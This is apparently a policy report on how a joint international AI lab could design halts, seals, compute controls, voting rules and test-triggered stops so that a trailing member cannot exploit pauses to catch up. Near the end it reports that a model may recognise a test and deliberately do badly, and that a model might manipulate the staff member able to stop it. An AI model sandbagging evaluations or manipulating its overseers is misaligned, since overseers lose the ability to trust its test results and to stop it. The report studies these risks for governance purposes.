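Gan calculates how much a lab gains by slowing a follower down. Cutting the follower's own research by a small percentage lengthens the catch-up time by that percentage of the raw lead. The same cut in diffusion lengthens it by that percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. In his central case, the raw lead and the difference are both six months, so a 10% cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

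Against a stronger follower, a cut in its own research delays catch-up more than an equal cut in diffusion. A near rival that has mobilized its chips might catch up in 7.6 months from six months behind, a difference of only 1.6 months. A 10% cut in diffusion then adds less than 0.2 months, while a 10% cut in the rival's own research still adds about 0.6. Secrecy therefore helps least against the follower that the leader has most reason to worry about.

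Gan also tries larger cuts in his full calibration. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the 12-month catch-up time, slowing its own research by 25% adds 1.5, and halving diffusion adds 2.9. Ending diffusion altogether would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to about 20, by his formula for a follower that copies nothing. By the same formula, the mobilized near rival's time would rise only from 7.6 months to about 9.2.

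He does not model what these cuts would cost or whether anyone could make them. Governments usually try to slow a rival with trade restrictions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against distillation, to give the US more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. A joint lab could hardly impose such measures on one of its members, so it would need rules that the trailing member accepts when it joins.

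### Stopping national programs along with the lab

The most direct rule would stop every national program above a set level of compute on the day the lab halts. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt works only if it extends to all countries. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the US and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A joint lab could therefore halt briefly without binding every country, as long as the rule bound its nearest rival.

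This rule removes the near rival's reason to call a needless halt, but it also increases the loss from every halt, including justified ones. A member that considers an accident 99 times as bad as a needless halt should stop the lab once the chance of danger passes 1%. If stopping its companies as well makes a needless halt three times as bad, the member waits until the chance is 2.9%, and the lab keeps running through some dangers that would have led to a halt without the rule. The leading member probably has the most companies to stop, so its threshold would rise the most.

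A trailing member could get around the rule by finishing a large training run the week before it calls the halt. It could then spend the halt improving that model with many runs below the limit, or move researchers to a country that has not joined. Hidden chips would matter less in a short halt. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a covert program would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal. Under Gan's square-root assumption, the program would work at about 18% of their speed and need nearly three years to repeat six months of their progress.

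### Sealing staff, code and weights

A seal would close the lab's archive, lock its newest weights and keep its researchers from joining national programs until the halt ends. The weights are the easiest to secure, since under Forethought's plan at least six founders would have to act together to decrypt them. Researchers are harder to restrict because a democracy cannot confine them to the lab, but the lab could keep paying them to do safety work and write a waiting period into their contracts.

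The seal protects the lead but reduces safety somewhat. Researchers outside the lab could no longer check its work, and those inside might lose access to the model they most need to study. Plan A would instead have companies publish their research. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo argues that this openness improves safety research and makes it easier for others to notice unsafe practices. A joint lab cannot be this open and also keep its methods from a trailing member.

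In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Tom Davidson suggests a partial solution aimed at small covert programs. Developers could favor algorithms that work only with a great deal of compute, and design chips and software together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. Algorithms that need a large data center would not hold back a close rival that has one, but software that runs well only on the lab's chips might.

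A member that expected to call a halt would copy what it wanted beforehand. After the seal, it could still query the lab's released models through ordinary accounts, and its researchers would remember what they had learned. The rule would work best if the lab limited access to its code at all times, but that would make the lab a less attractive place to work together.

### Holding idle compute jointly

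When training stops, many of the lab's chips will sit idle, and members will want their share back. Under joint control, the lab would keep those chips until the halt ends. Joint control could also cover chips in national programs that the halt leaves idle, so that nobody can secretly use them.

The effect depends on how many of a follower's chips the lab actually holds. Under Gan's square-root assumption, the lab would have to hold 44% of the follower's research chips to slow the follower's research by 25%. If the lab held nine-tenths, a follower that is six months behind and does all its own research on half the leader's compute would need about fourteen and a half months to catch up instead of six.

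A joint lab could put its chips to other uses when it halts research. IFP proposes that when AI research crosses a dangerous threshold, developers should shift compute and talent to serving customers, building applications and making AI safer. In a joint lab, this would make a needless halt less harmful, because members would at least get more use out of existing models. Among the Plan A team's smaller proposals, Rodriguez and Cox list a similar requirement that companies use 80% of their compute for customers and 20% for research. Under this rule, a program that had used half of its compute for research would lose about 37% of its research speed.

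A member could evade joint control by declaring that its chips are in use for hospitals or defense, or by contributing few chips. Releasing chips too slowly can also reduce safety, because researchers who want to test a suspicious model may need thousands of them at short notice.

For a longer halt, Plan A relies on the threat to destroy new data centers if the deal fails. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each country would control the kill switches for its rival's new compute. Davidson says the chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running.

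By Davidson's figures, this would undo the trailing state's gains relative to the leader. In the plan's scenario for 2040, the US has 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Countries also keep some chips in storage, where the threat does not reach them. The US has 80% of these and China 8%, which matches the old balance. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the US to having a tenth as much.

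China would therefore have little reason to carry out the threat, even if the US cheated first. It would lose its data centers and fall further behind in chips. Davidson thinks this is the plan's most serious weakness, because the two governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would by then make up most of the economy. He suggests that if a country breaks the treaty, highly reliable AI systems could bomb its data centers without human approval. That would require trusting AI with weapons, although the pause exists because people do not yet trust AI.

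More members would complicate the threat further. Davidson points out that if Europe also reached the frontier, some of its data centers would be within China's reach and others within America's. The US would then depend on China to stop Europe, and China and Europe could cheat together. He would rather stop building chips and factories first and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, although he accepts that progress through chips is probably safer. The problem is smaller for a halt of a few months, so locking up chips should be enough. Destroying them only becomes relevant if the halt lasts for years.

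### Inspecting the member that calls the halt

The rules could require a member that requests a long halt to open its national program to inspectors, and freeze it, before the other members consider the request. The other large programs would stop once the halt began. This sequence is meant to ensure that a member with a bad motive gives up more by making a request than a member with a good motive does.

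A member that fears the lab's next model loses little by freezing its national program, because it already uses the lab's best existing model and the program would produce nothing better for some months. But a freeze removes the whole benefit of a halt for a member that wants to catch up, since that member needs its program to run at full speed while the lab is halted.

The table below measures gains and losses in months of delay to the lab's next models. A six-month halt counts as a loss of six, and cutting the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point again counts as a gain of three. Without the rule, a near rival that mostly copies narrows the gap by 4.1 months. With the rule, it doesn't narrow the gap and also bears the burden of inspection.

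| The near rival's reason for calling the halt | Net gain without the rule | With the rule, inspection costs 1 unit | With the rule, inspection costs 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| It expects the halt to cut risk by 3 points and does not care about position | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| It expects no cut in risk and values a month of position at 2 units | 2.2 | −7 | −10 |
| It expects a cut of 1 point and values a month of position at 1 unit | 1.1 | −4 | −7 |

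When inspection is a light burden, only the frightened member still calls the halt. The member with mixed motives also stops calling it, which seems right because it would lose more from the halt than it would gain from the lower risk. When inspection is a heavy burden, the frightened member doesn't call the halt either, and the lab misses a warning it should have received.

Inspection could easily be that harmful to a near rival, which may have military projects in the same data centers or chips that it obtained in spite of export controls. It may also not want the leader to learn how weak its program is. Refusing inspection would therefore be poor evidence of bad faith. The lab could reduce the harm by using inspectors from a neutral technical body, who would report only whether the program had stopped. A member with real secrets might still prefer to hand over control of its chips and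 keep its code private.

A partner that is far behind has no large AI program to freeze, so the other partners can't judge its motives by whether it accepts inspection. It couldn't use a halt to catch up, but a near rival might pay it to call one. A month's delay costs a small economy much less than a large one, so a small payment might be enough. Once a halt begins, the freeze therefore has to cover every large program, whoever called the halt, so that a near rival gains nothing by acting through another partner.

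The rule also provides no way to detect a member that wants a freeze only to stop falling further behind. It is too slow for an emergency because inspectors might need weeks, while a dangerous model could cause harm in hours. The lab would therefore need a way to stop training briefly before any inspection.

### Needless halts and missed ones

Rules about motives reduce the number of insincere votes, but the lab must still decide how many votes a halt should require. Suppose nine members have one vote each. One wants to catch up and always votes to halt. The other eight vote honestly but make mistakes. Each has a 70% chance of voting to halt when the next stage of training is dangerous and a 20% chance when it is safe. Five out of 100 stages are dangerous.

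| Votes needed to halt | Needless halts (out of 95 safe stages) | Dangerous stages that go ahead (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 47 | Fewer than 0.01 |
| 6 of 9 | 1 | About 1 |

If all nine members were honest, the lower threshold would produce only 25 needless halts. The one insincere member nearly doubles that number, because with its vote, two mistaken members are enough to stop the lab. At the higher threshold, the insincere member hardly matters, but the lab goes ahead with about one of the five dangerous stages.

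Which threshold is better depends on how bad an accident would be. If missing one dangerous stage does as much harm as 99 needless halts, the lower threshold does as much harm as 48 needless halts and the higher one as much as 97. The two are equally good when a missed danger is about 48 times as bad as a needless halt. Somebody who fears extinction will readily choose the lower threshold. But the calculation assumes that members err independently. If they all rely on the same tests, they will tend to err together, and neither threshold will protect them as well as it does in the table.

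### Halts that lapse unless members renew them

The lab could use both thresholds, with three votes starting a one-month halt and six extending it. Researchers would spend the month finding out whether the danger is real.

How well this rule works depends on the research that the lab can do in a month. If that research helps enough that each honest member recognizes a danger 90% of the time at the second vote and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, almost no needless halt would last longer than the month, and fewer than one in a hundred dangerous stages would go ahead. But if the members learn nothing and vote as before, the lab will still proceed with about a fifth of the dangerous stages, just a month later.

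Hastings-Woodhouse instead puts the burden on those who want to resume training. In her plan for a laboratory run by the US government, training resumes after a pause only if the technical team convinces the board that continuing is safe, and she lists resumption as an example of a decision that should need a supermajority. This is safer when everyone on the board wants the project to succeed. But if a joint lab required six of nine members to approve a restart, four could block it indefinitely, and one of them might be using the time to catch up.

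A lapse rule has a loophole. When the first month ends, the trailing member can cite a new danger and start another halt with three votes, and a different member can call the next one. The lab could close this loophole by capping the months per year it can spend in halts that lack a six-vote majority. But if a real danger appeared after the lab reached the cap, the members would need six votes to halt.

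### Test results instead of votes

If a failed test stops training automatically, a member cannot start a halt simply by voting for one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes limits that would force the project to stop until it has effective safeguards. The project would test models regularly, each time it scales up compute by a certain factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance. Staff would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to stop training, leaving some time to prepare.

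The frequency of testing matters. Hastings-Woodhouse compared the companies' own policies in 2025 and found that OpenAI tested at every doubling of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. During a tenfold increase, OpenAI's schedule would require three tests and the other two would require one each.

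Fixed limits could also help members who disagree about the danger reach an agreement. As IFP points out, some people oppose slowing AI research because they doubt it will ever speed up as much as others fear. They can accept a limit they never expect to reach. Forethought applies a similar idea to countries in its proposal that the US pause for a month once AI crosses a defined threshold.

But the tests are not yet good enough to rely on this heavily. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Many tests also measure abilities far below the level at which a catastrophe becomes possible. She recommends developing harder tests, such as one that checks whether a model can guide an amateur through the whole process of making a biological weapon. If clear evidence shows that good tests will not be ready in time, she says, that should lead to a pause.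 She concludes that pauses are likely, because developers probably cannot yet prove that a much more advanced model is safe.

Her conclusion is uncomfortable for the leading member of a joint lab, because a strict standard of proof could stop the lab for a long time even if nobody acts in bad faith. A trailing member would keep catching up during the halt if its national program were still running. That member could also bargain for a limit just above what its own program can do and just below what the lab will do next, so that an apparently neutral test would trigger the halt. Independent experts could choose the limits, but the members would still have to agree on the experts.

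Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought of, so the lab would still need the brief staff stops in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan. Staff would order these stops through one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model while on duty so that it could not manipulate that person. If the threat seemed credible, the board and a senior government official would hear of it within hours. The President could also order a stop through the colleague on duty, because the data center would have no network connection for a remote switch.

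She compares this with Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. A joint lab could adopt the rule almost unchanged. Engineers from a trailing member might abuse it, but a stop of a few hours would not help that member catch up. For longer stops, the lab could require agreement from staff of at least two members. That requirement is this report's inference, not part of her plan.

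### Safety research that everyone shares

A halt gives safety researchers time to catch up with the models, and the members can agree to share the findings. Gan considers a strong version, in which both countries must do the same amount of safety research while they keep the agreement. A follower that cheats still needs the same time to catch up, but keeping the agreement becomes safer and so more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile.

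In his simulation, matching the follower's safety research to the leader's lowers the chance of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. He then applies the same proportional cut to his agreement game, where the chance of a catastrophe during a mutual pause falls from 10% to 6.8%. The shortest response window that can support the agreement drops from 6.89 months to 5.44, and the agreement can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

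The benefit would be smaller with a stronger follower. If the same cut in risk applied, an agreement with the mobilized near rival could last until roughly month eight instead of month two and a half. An agreement with a follower that does all its own research on half the leader's compute would become possible, but only for two months. An agreement with a follower that has as much compute as the leader would remain impossible. Gan warns that the exercise shows only the size of the effect, because it applies a simulated cut to a number he chose himself.

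Members would also have to check that everyone does the research. In Gan's example, the agreement still gains time as long as these checks add less than 27% to the cost of monitoring. Inspectors already in the data centers could probably do much of the checking. It would be harder to stop a trailing member from carrying on with capability work and calling it safety research. The lab could make this riskier by requiring every national program to publish its safety experiments, but a member could still keep the useful part of a result to itself.

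Sharing may be worth this risk even if the follower never stops. In one of Gan's scenarios, both countries' programs remain dangerous until each has finished developing its AI. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance of a catastrophe is still 94%. If the follower also adopts half of what the leader's safety researchers learn, the chance falls to 47%. The scenario starts with very high risk, but the drop gives the leading member a reason to keep sharing safety results with a trailing member it suspects of using the halt to catch up.
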